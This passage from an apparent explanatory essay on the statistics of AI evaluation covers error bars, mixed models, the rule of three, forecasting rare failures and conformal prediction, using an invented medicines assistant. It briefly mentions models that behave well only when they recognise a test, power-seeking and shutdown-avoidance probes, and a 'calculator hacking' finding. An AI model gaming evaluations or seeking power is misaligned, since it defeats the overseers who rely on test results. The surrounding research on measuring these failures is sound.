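The observed score estimates both. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from drawing outputs. For generalised accuracy, there is also uncertainty from drawing questions. With one answer per question, the squared standard errors are

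Benchmark: (average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*

Generalised: (average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of *pᵢ*) / *n*

The usual formula, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the average score and *n* the number of questions, estimates the uncertainty in a model's accuracy on questions of the same kind as those in the test. NIST shows that the resulting intervals are much too wide for accuracy on the test questions themselves. A test can therefore reliably show a difference between two models on its own questions without showing which is better on questions of that kind. The wider interval applies to the user with the two drugs.

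### One score, several systems

The sum in the generalised formula depends only on the average. Let *p* be the average of the *pᵢ*. Then

average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) = *p* − average of *pᵢ*²

variance of *pᵢ* = average of *pᵢ*² − *p*²

Adding the two lines cancels the average of *pᵢ*² and leaves

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of *pᵢ*

The first term on the right measures inconsistency within questions, and the second measures the difference between questions. At an average of 96%, they add up to 0.0384, but the split between them can be in any proportion. The table applies this to the three possible assistants described at the start, which all average 96%.

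| Assistant | Within questions | Between questions | Standard error, benchmark | Standard error, generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% chance on every question | 0.0384 | 0 | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| Always right on 96% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 0 | 0.0384 | 0 | 0.88 points |
| Always right on 90%, 60% chance on the rest | 0.0240 | 0.0144 | 0.69 points | 0.88 points |

One run per question cannot tell them apart, because a randomly drawn question gets a right answer with probability 0.96 from any of them.

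Changing the temperature can change whether a model's scores vary mostly between answers to the same question or mostly between questions. *Adding Error Bars* gives the example of yes-or-no questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score is 50%, and the total variance of 1/4 divides into 1/6 within questions and 1/12 between them. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every success probability becomes 0 or 1. The average is still 50%, but all the variance is now between questions. Wang found a similar shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from sampling outputs, and at 0.2 most came from sampling questions, while the total stayed about the same.

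Real systems probably fall between the extremes. Wang found that the beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p* fits the spread of success probabilities well on many tests. It divides the variance equally between the two terms. At an average of 96%, it implies that about 83% of questions have a success probability above 99%, while about 3% have one below 50%. Wang fitted the distribution to the pooled answers of models with similar accuracy, so a single model could have a different spread. But if the medicines assistant's spread were similar, few questions would have a success probability near 96%.

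Mustahsan and colleagues report the between-question share of the variance, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. On the hardest tasks in GAIA, a test of agents that search and use tools, GPT-4o with search averaged 6.6% with a share of 0.30, and GPT-5 averaged 44.2% with a share of 0.63. They treat a higher share as a sign of reliability and say that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the share also rises. That rule is too strict, as the first two assistants in the table show. The one with a 96% chance of answering each question correctly has a share of zero, which they would class as poor reliability, while the one that always fails the same questions has a share of one. Mustahsan and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that a low share can also mean that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty.

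The decomposition also explains NIST's contrast between table puzzles and logic puzzles. Both averaged roughly 83%, but results varied more between questions for the table puzzles and more within questions for the logic puzzles. For one model with that average, the two terms must add up to 0.141, so more variation between questions means less within them. NIST's figures combine several models of different ability, so the tradeoff is approximate. If a model has solved a particular table puzzle once, there is good reason to expect it to succeed again, and less reason with a logic puzzle.

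### What a mixed model adds

NIST obtained this contrast with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The data came from 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite. In a simple mixed model, AI model *j* has an ability *aⱼ*, question *i* has a difficulty *dᵢ*, and the chance of a right answer *pᵢⱼ* follows

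log(*pᵢⱼ* / (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)) = *aⱼ* − *dᵢ*

The left side is the log odds, which can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. If an assistant has a 96% chance on a question of average difficulty, its log odds are about 3.2. A question two units harder lowers the chance to 76%, and one four units harder lowers it to 31%. The word "mixed" refers to combining fixed quantities, here the abilities, with random ones, here the difficulties, which come from a bell curve.

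The advantage of this method is that it uses each model's answers to help estimate the abilities of the others. If most of the 22 models fail a question, it is probably hard, and that helps in estimating the ability of each model that tried it. NIST's accuracy estimates were much the same as those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The method also estimates the difficulty of each question, and NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for these models.

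The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that a hard question is equally hard for every model. An assistant with fixed blind spots fits this version poorly, since a success probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against their data, which NIST counts as a benefit because a poor fit can reveal faults in the benchmark. But the medicines company would gain little, because it has only one model and one answer per question. Any estimate of how widely difficulties vary would come from the assumptions rather than from its data.

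A mixed model can also treat subjects as draws from a wider population. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) applied one to the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average across all questions is about 78%, closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The mixed model instead put overall performance midway between the two subjects' scores, with an interval wide enough to cover both. That width is sensible if "overall" includes untested subjects, since two subjects are a small sample.

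Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional standard errors make the result for each subject look too certain. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which is bound to be about twice as wide. For the coding questions, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, while theirs runs from 44% to 49%.

### No failures in 500

Suppose the evaluators also looked for something worse than an ordinary mistake, such as a recommendation to take a lethal dose, and found none in the 500 answers. If the true rate of such answers is π, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

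(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small trials of new treatments. With *n* = 500, it is 0.597%. For small π, log(1 − π) is close to −π, and log 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. A failure rate above 0.6% would have produced at least one failure in the test more than 95% of the time.

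In a million similar uses, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 6,000 recommendations of a lethal dose. The true number could be far lower, or zero, because the bound is only the highest rate that the test did not rule out. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate how often some of them occur.

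The bound can also be too low. If only 50 of the questions gave the assistant a chance to recommend a dose, the relevant *n* is 50, and the bound rises to 5.8%. If the 500 questions came in 100 groups that the assistant always passes or fails as a whole, the bound is 3.0%. Evaluators would need about 300,000 independent answers without a failure to lower the bound to one in 100,000.

### From the average to one answer

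The user can read 96% as the chance that the assistant is right about the two drugs if their question is a random draw from the population that the test sampled and they know nothing else about it. The chance of a correct answer is then the average success probability across the population, with each question weighted by its chance of being drawn. This average is the generalised accuracy.

Uncertainty about the average makes little difference to a single prediction, and matters much less than the assumption that the next question is drawn at random. If every accuracy was equally plausible before the test, then after 480 right answers to 500 questions, the chance of a right answer to the next randomly drawn question is (480 + 1) / (500 + 2), or 95.8%. With the same score on 50,000 questions, it would be 96.0%.

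Under that assumption, 96% is a reasonable figure for both of the extreme assistants, but for different reasons. If the assistant has a 96% chance of answering each question correctly, the figure is how often it would answer this one correctly. If it always fails the same questions, whether it gets this one right is already settled, and the 96% reflects the user's ignorance of whether this is one of them. Any clue about that can change the figure. The user already knows that the question is about a drug interaction, and the assistant's success rate on such questions may be quite different.

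The other part of the assumption is that the question comes from the tested population. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, points out that people report a score such as 430 out of 500 because they expect it to generalise beyond those items. The 500 marks alone can't justify this expectation. A program containing only the 500 medicine questions and the assistant's recorded answers would also score 96%, but it would have no answer to the question about the two drugs.

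Nobody thinks the assistant is such a list, but the reasons for ruling it out are assumptions from outside the test. They come from knowledge of how developers build and train language models, or from experience with other questions. Ruling out a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test also requires outside assumptions.

Random sampling can rule out a program that has answers to only a short list of questions, provided the evaluators draw the test questions after the developers have finished the system. If they draw 500 from a pool of 100,000, a program with answers to only 500 of the pool would be expected to have answers to about two or three of those drawn. The evaluators don't need to know how the program works. But the conclusion applies only to that pool, and only if the system treats a test question as it would treat the same question from a user.

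The medicines test had no such pool if the pharmacists simply wrote 500 questions that seemed suitable. Applying the 96% to the two drugs then depends on a judgement that users' questions are similar enough to the pharmacists' questions. The interval from 93.9% to 97.4% doesn't allow for that judgement being wrong.

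## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

None of the assistant's 500 answers recommended a lethal dose, but by the rule of three it could still recommend one thousands of times in a million uses, and adding questions lowers this upper limit only slowly. Evaluators can instead learn more from each question. A question asked once without a failure gets the same mark whether the assistant would fail on it once in 50 attempts or once in a billion.

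### A failure probability for each question

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability of a query, where a query is any message to the model. It is the probability that a single sampled output shows a named behaviour:

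*p*(*x*) = P(output shows the behaviour, given query *x*)

If the behaviour is "gives a wrong answer", this is one minus the success probability. For a lethal dose, it should be tiny for almost every query. Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk from *n* queries *x*₁, …, *xₙ*:

Worst-query risk = the largest of *p*(*x*₁), …, *p*(*xₙ*)

Behaviour frequency = the share of queries with *p*(*x*) > τ, for a chosen threshold τ

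Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(*x*₁)) × (1 − *p*(*x*₂)) × … × (1 − *p*(*xₙ*))

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. The table compares two invented assistants that each receive a million queries.

| Measure | Every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure | One query fails 63% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.000001 | 0.63 |
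| Behaviour frequency (τ = 0.5) | 0 | One in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

The aggregate risk is the same, but a developer who finds the single bad query can block it, while the other assistant has no particular query to block. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the aggregate risk was high even though no individual query failed often.

### Extending a line from 1,000 queries to 100,000

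The largest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries will usually be higher than the largest among 1,000, because a larger sample has more chances to include a bad query. The forecast estimates how fast this maximum rises as the number of queries grows.

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries from the population that the model will face in use. Estimate each one's elicitation probability, either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular failing text.
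2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
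4. Extend the line to the share of interest. For the top 1 in *n* queries, *S* = 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *a*ψ + *b*, which gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))). (The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before *b*, which does not follow from the line above it.)

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 0.01. Their scores are −1.933 and −1.527. The line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58, which gives the top 1-in-100,000 query a score of −0.716 and a probability of about 0.13. A quicker method uses the fact that −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, when the share becomes ten times smaller. Two more such steps take it to 3.07 and then 2.05, and exp(−2.05) is about 0.13.

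If evaluators had asked each of those 1,000 queries once, they would probably have seen no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that the model fails on about one in every eight times it is asked.

The method assumes that log *S* is close to a straight line for high scores. Under fairly general conditions, according to extreme value theory (the statistics of the largest values in a sample), the maximum of many draws follows one of three families of distribution. The assumption holds for one of them, the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with how a model's training error falls as training continues. That analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts were.

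### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers checked their forecasts on deployments small enough to measure. They had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude models from 2024. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling.

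The forecast worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

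For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can make a dangerous release look acceptable. The method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. For behaviour frequency, the bell curve's errors were 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 for the line. A small error in the height of the tail becomes a large error in how many queries lie beyond a threshold.

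Two other experiments were closer to ordinary evaluation. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated failure. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. In the other, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under up to 100,000 different standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant. When no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the 0.18 for forecasts using the bell curve.

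A forecast can depend heavily on very few queries. In the worked example, the 1-in-1,000 figure could come from a single query. If that query's true probability is 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries drops from 0.13 to 0.04, and if it is 0.02, the forecast rises to 0.29. The published method gives no margin of error. It was tested on deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the samples. Jones and colleagues expect it to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

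### Importance sampling

Estimating a small probability by direct sampling requires many outputs. With *k* sampled outputs, the standard error as a fraction of a small probability *p* is about 1/√(*kp*). Evaluators need about a million outputs for one query to estimate a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10%.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a different model, an altered copy in which the failure is common, and correcting for the alteration. Let *P*(*o*) be the probability that the original model writes output *o*, and *Q*(*o*) the probability that the altered copy does. Let *h*(*o*) be 1 if *o* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Then

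*p* = Σ *P*(*o*) *h*(*o*) = Σ *Q*(*o*) × [*P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*)] × *h*(*o*)

where the sums run over all possible outputs. The right-hand side is an average over outputs of the altered copy, so evaluators can estimate it from *k* samples *o*₁, …, *oₖ*:

estimate of *p* = (1/*k*) Σ [*P*(*oᵢ*)/*Q*(*oᵢ*)] × *h*(*oᵢ*)

Suppose the assistant recommends a lethal dose in one of every 10,000 answers to a particular query. The altered copy does so in one of every ten, and is 1,000 times as likely as the assistant to produce any given failing answer. Among 1,000 answers from the copy, about 100 will be failures. Weighting each failure by 1/1,000 gives an estimated failure rate for the assistant of 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the assistant itself would most likely contain no failures.

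The estimate is right on average as long as the altered copy can produce every failure that the original can, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the failure takes two forms. The original produces the first with probability 0.00001 and the second with probability 0.00009, while the copy produces them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.000001. Nearly every batch of 1,000 outputs from the copy will then contain about 100 failures of the first form and none of the second, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true value. About one batch in 1,000 will contain the second form, and its weight will raise the estimate to roughly 900 times the true value. These errors cancel when averaged over many batches, but evaluators usually have only one.

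### What repeated sampling found

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five small open-weight models. They first measured how often the models gave harmful answers by brute-force sampling, using 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

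An AI judge marked these answers, more than three million per model, and even a very reliable judge would make some mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to produce harm at least once on 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge did better. Even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were false alarms, the false-alarm rate was about one in 50,000, which could explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. This assumes that the judge was equally reliable on both models' answers.

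Importance sampling generally matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The brute-force estimates are themselves imprecise for rare failures, because ten failures in 10,000 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tried the method on harmless but leading questions that might draw out flattery or invented facts, which is closer to the medicines assistant's situation. The method saved more samples on flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

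They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. This often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in seven million to one in 700. That was the largest increase among the 25 versions, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. Still, an elicitation probability applies only to an exact wording, so a low figure for "Can I take these together?" doesn't guarantee a low one for "OK to combine these?"

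To predict the risk from new wordings, Angell and colleagues combined the estimates for many queries. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a failure probability above τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. They estimated *F* from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the risk in the remaining 70% well. The split was random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both parts. That makes this an easier test than predicting the risk from questions on new subjects.

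### The methods of July to October 2026

Four later papers deal with weaknesses in this approach. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts from the remark that "zero is not a rate". In its example, 2,000 answers sampled before safety training and 2,000 sampled after it typically contain no failures, so a developer can't tell whether the training helped. Settling the question by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

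Their method measures the failure rate in an altered version of the model where failures are common, estimates how quickly the logarithm of that rate falls as the model is changed back toward the original, and extends that line to the original. Of 41 estimates for a model that writes short pieces of code, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The two-forms problem occurred in the same experiments. On one programming task, the altered model produced none of the failures found in the direct count, and importance sampling gave about 1/77 of the true rate. On another, it gave 11 times the true rate. The extended line was within about a third of the true rate on both tasks. Where the altered model did reproduce nearly all the failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. An evaluator can't know in advance which situation applies, because finding out requires the large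 direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues used their own altered models for the comparison, so those of Angell and colleagues might have reproduced more of the failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate much smaller probabilities, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in the small model GPT-2, direct sampling took on average more than 800 times as much computing as their method, even counting the computing used to prepare the altered copy. That preparation saves computing overall only for very rare events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about one in 10,000, the method took more than twice as much computing as direct sampling.

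Most of the events in this study were the appearance of a particular token in a text of at most 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose them because their true probability can be calculated precisely from the model's token probabilities, which is impossible for most real failures. Longer texts are harder because the weight *P*/*Q* is a product of one ratio per token, so a consistent 5% mismatch over 500 tokens changes it by a factor of about 40 billion. Yang and colleagues also warn that stable-looking weights don't prove that the altered copy covers every way of failing, since the missing failures never appear in the sample.

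*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of an altered copy. The method starts many answers, pauses partway, and sorts the unfinished texts into groups. It then copies texts from small groups, drops some from large ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look worrying, and each has a weight of 0.01. The method might continue them as 50 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.0004. Each copy that ends in a failure would add 0.0004 to the estimated failure rate.

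This estimate is also right on average however the method groups the texts, but bad grouping wastes the effort. On one story-writing prompt, 91% of runs with random groups found no failures and gave an estimate of zero. With the best groups, the average over 40 runs came within 5% of the reference value of about one in 80,000. Individual runs still varied by more than the probability itself, so one run could easily mislead. The method's advantage was clearest when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of failure after sampling and reused the old samples. Their estimates stayed within a few per cent of the reference in most cases, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were up to 58% off. This would help a company that at first counts only lethal doses as failures and later decides to include dangerous ones.

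Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a different source of rarity, random inputs to a model that always picks its most probable token. They estimate how often an input leads to a particular next token from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. So far this covers only single tokens in models with one to four layers. More generally, they show that the better method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised. Their own estimates were less biased than those of an older method that tends to overestimate, but the older method scored better when the penalty for underestimates was heavy. For lethal doses, many evaluators would accept some false alarms in return for fewer underestimates.

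| Method | What it estimates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The highest failure probability among many queries | Many outputs per query, or token probabilities |
| Angell and colleagues | Failure probability of one query | Model weights and examples of the behaviour |
| Parulekar and Liu | Chance that a random input leads to a given token | Internal activations |
| Yang and colleagues | Failure probability of one query | Model weights and a numerical signal that tracks the failure |
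| Reichherzer and colleagues | Failure probability before and after safety training | Token probabilities from both versions |
| Liu and colleagues | Failure probability of one query | Internal representations and a program that scores unfinished answers |

If the medicines company rents its model from a developer, it can probably only ask the model questions repeatedly. It could still sample each of its 500 questions a few hundred times and extend a line from the worst ten. For the other methods, it would need the developer's help or an open-weight model.

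### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods require someone to identify the failure first. The company can estimate the rate of lethal doses because someone thought to look for them. OpenAI's deployment simulation found calculator hacking through an open-ended search, and sampling for other behaviours, however extensive, would not have measured how often it occurred.

A grader also has to recognise the failure. Importance sampling does not correct a grader's false alarms, which matter more the rarer the failure is. A grader can recognise a lethal dose by comparing it with a published limit, but recognising a wrong answer about the two drugs requires knowing whether they are safe together, and anyone who knows that can tell the user directly.

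Finally, the tail in use has to resemble the tail in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets of queries come from the same population, and they point out that people trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it. Ordinary users can break the assumption too. If the pharmacists wrote 500 clear questions, the worst ten are of little use for predicting how the assistant will handle a message that gives a child's weight in pounds instead of the expected kilograms.

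Within these limits, an estimate for one query can reveal a risk that an average hides. If the company knew which questions had a one-in-five chance of a dangerous answer, it could send them to a pharmacist before any user got one. But an elicitation probability is a property of the question, so it is the same for users who get a wrong answer as for those who get a right one.

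## Applying a group's success rate to one answer

No evaluator asked the assistant about these two drugs, so any success rate the user applies to the answer must come from other questions. Suppose the test report gives separate results for commonly and rarely prescribed drugs. The assistant correctly answered 446 of the 450 questions about common drugs (99.1%), but only 34 of the 50 about rare ones (68%). If one of the user's drugs is rare, 68% is a better guide than the overall 96%. The 95% Wilson interval for the 68% rate runs from 54% to 79%.

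A reference class is the group of past cases whose success rate someone applies to a new case. The user's question belongs to several reference classes. It is also about a drug interaction, and the assistant got 42 of 50 interaction questions right in the earlier breakdown. Neither class contains the other, so someone might use only the questions that belong to both, and then only those about bleeding.

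| Reference class | Right | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 480 of 500 | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Interactions | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Rare drugs | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| Interactions involving a rare drug | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| The same, about bleeding | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |

The last class is the most similar to the user's question, but it provides almost no information. Its interval is wide enough to fit both an assistant that usually fails on such questions and one that almost never fails. The class has only four questions, so one more failure would have lowered the rate from 75% to 50%.

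### Relevance against precision

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give the example of a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer was like Alice in every way, so the insurer has to accept looser matches to get enough data. It can choose those matches in many ways, and the death rate it gets depends on which differences from Alice it ignores.

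The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. That favours rare drugs over all drugs, but it doesn't help with the choice between rare drugs and interactions, because the overlap is too small to give a reliable rate. Roth and Tolbert quote a sharper version of this problem. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Ten of the 1,000 were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he is classed with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if with the former boy scouts, and 33% if with the Canadians.

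Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, although people often attribute it only to frequentism, which defines a probability as a rate within some class. Someone who treats probability as a personal degree of belief can avoid it only by leaving unexplained why that degree should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of a right answer is 68% given that the drug is rare and 84% given that the question is about an interaction, and these figures don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one a person should act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a patient's probability a degree of belief doesn't tell a doctor which facts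 should determine it.

Knowing what causes failures can help evaluators choose how to divide the questions. Grouping them by how rare the drug is makes sense because less has been written about rare drugs, so the model had less to learn from. The number of letters in a drug's name is a poor basis for grouping, even if it happens to separate failures from successes in this test. Evaluators who try 100 ways of dividing 500 questions will probably find some small class with a very low success rate by chance, so they should choose the classes before they look at the results.

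Someone who chooses the wrong group may also overlook better evidence that is easy to see. Roth and Tolbert cite the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club, who was ordered by a white woman to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But she could have seen that Franklin wasn't an attendant, because they all wore uniforms and he didn't.

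### Turning past errors into a set of answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers, built so that such sets contain the truth with a chosen frequency. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version called split conformal prediction. As a numerical example, suppose a program estimates how many hours a drug stays in the blood, and its builders want a range that contains the true figure 95% of the time.

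1. They give the finished program 99 new questions with known answers and record the size of each error.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. Suppose it is six hours.
3. For every later question, they report the program's estimate plus or minus six hours. An estimate of 20 hours becomes a range from 14 to 26.

The method works because the error on the next question, when ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, and so no larger than six hours. This holds however the program works and however its errors are distributed, provided the next question comes from the same population as the 99. If users ask about different kinds of drugs, the guarantee no longer applies.

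For a question with a few possible answers, the builders can use the score the program gives each one. Suppose the options are "safe together", "safe with monitoring" and "unsafe", with scores that add up to 1. The error on an old question is one minus the score of the correct answer. If the error in position 95 is 0.9, each new set includes every answer with a score of at least 0.1. Scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would then give a set containing "safe together" and "safe with monitoring". The user would learn that the program could not rule out a need for monitoring, which they would not learn from "safe together" alone.

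### Coverage on average and coverage for each question

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth. Split conformal prediction guarantees a chosen level of coverage on average over all the questions that might come up. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

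The medicines test has the same weakness. A set containing only the assistant's own answer has 96% coverage on average, but only 68% for rare drugs. The user would prefer conditional coverage, a guarantee for their exact question.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee, for every individual question, a set or range of answers with at least a 95% chance of containing the right one. Barber and colleagues restate a proof of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose an AI answers a question about a pair of drugs, and nobody has marked an answer about that pair before. However many answers about other pairs were right, this pair could behave quite differently, and the guarantee would have to hold even then. For numerical answers, the method's ranges must therefore be infinitely long on average. For a yes-or-no question, it must include each answer at least 95% of the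 time, so it must include both at least 90% of the time. The exception is an input that keeps coming up, because evaluators can collect past results for it.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use a method with 99.5% coverage on average. Such a method misses 0.5% of cases, so even if all the misses fall within one such group, they are at most 0.5% / 10% = 5% of it. Their main theorem is that, without assumptions, any method that meets the requirement must give ranges about as wide as those from the crude approach.

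Under the crude approach, the medicines company's assistant could fail at most two of the 500 questions. It failed 20, an average failure rate of 4%. With that average, a group that makes up a tenth of the questions could fail as much as 40% of the time. The 32% failure rate for rare drugs is not far below that limit.

The demand is hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that nobody could name beforehand, such as one made up mostly of questions on which the method fails. The theorem rules out a guarantee that requires no assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assistant's answer about the two drugs is unreliable. Researchers have found methods that come closer to such a guarantee by adding assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several such methods. A common assumption is that similar inputs have similar outcomes, which is plausible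 for blood pressure in patients of similar ages. It is harder to accept for language models, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Guarantees for named groups

The company can still get a guarantee for groups that it names in advance. For rare drugs, it would sort only the errors on rare-drug questions and use them to build the sets for later rare-drug questions. These sets would contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time, regardless of the results for common drugs.

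Each group needs at least 19 cases for the method to be able to rule out any answers. With 19, the required position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the method uses the largest error. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and the method has to include every possible answer, as it would for the class of four questions about bleeding.

Groups can overlap. Barber and colleagues' method calculates a margin for every sufficiently large group that contains the new question and uses the widest. The user's question would get the wider of the margins for rare drugs and for interactions. This avoids having to choose between the two groups, but it makes the sets larger. There can even be infinitely many groups, such as "all patients similar to this one" for every possible patient, if there is enough data for the variety of groups. If the groups are so varied that they can pick out almost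 any subset of the data, the impossibility result applies again.

Roth and Tolbert discuss a related technique, multicalibration, which adjusts a predictor until its average forecast matches the actual success rate in each of many overlapping groups. They show that this eases the reference class problem for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two predictors of the assistant's success both match the data in every named group, but on 200 questions one forecasts 90% and the other 60%. Pharmacists can treat those questions as a new group and mark the answers. If 125 are right (62.5%), the 90% forecast was wrong for that group, and the predictor's builders can correct it. By repeating this process, they can remove any large disagreement over a large share of questions. Two predictors can still disagree about one pair of drugs, because a single marked answer cannot show whether 90% or 60%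 was the better forecast. Roth and Tolbert accept that this problem of the individual case remains.

### Predicting success question by question

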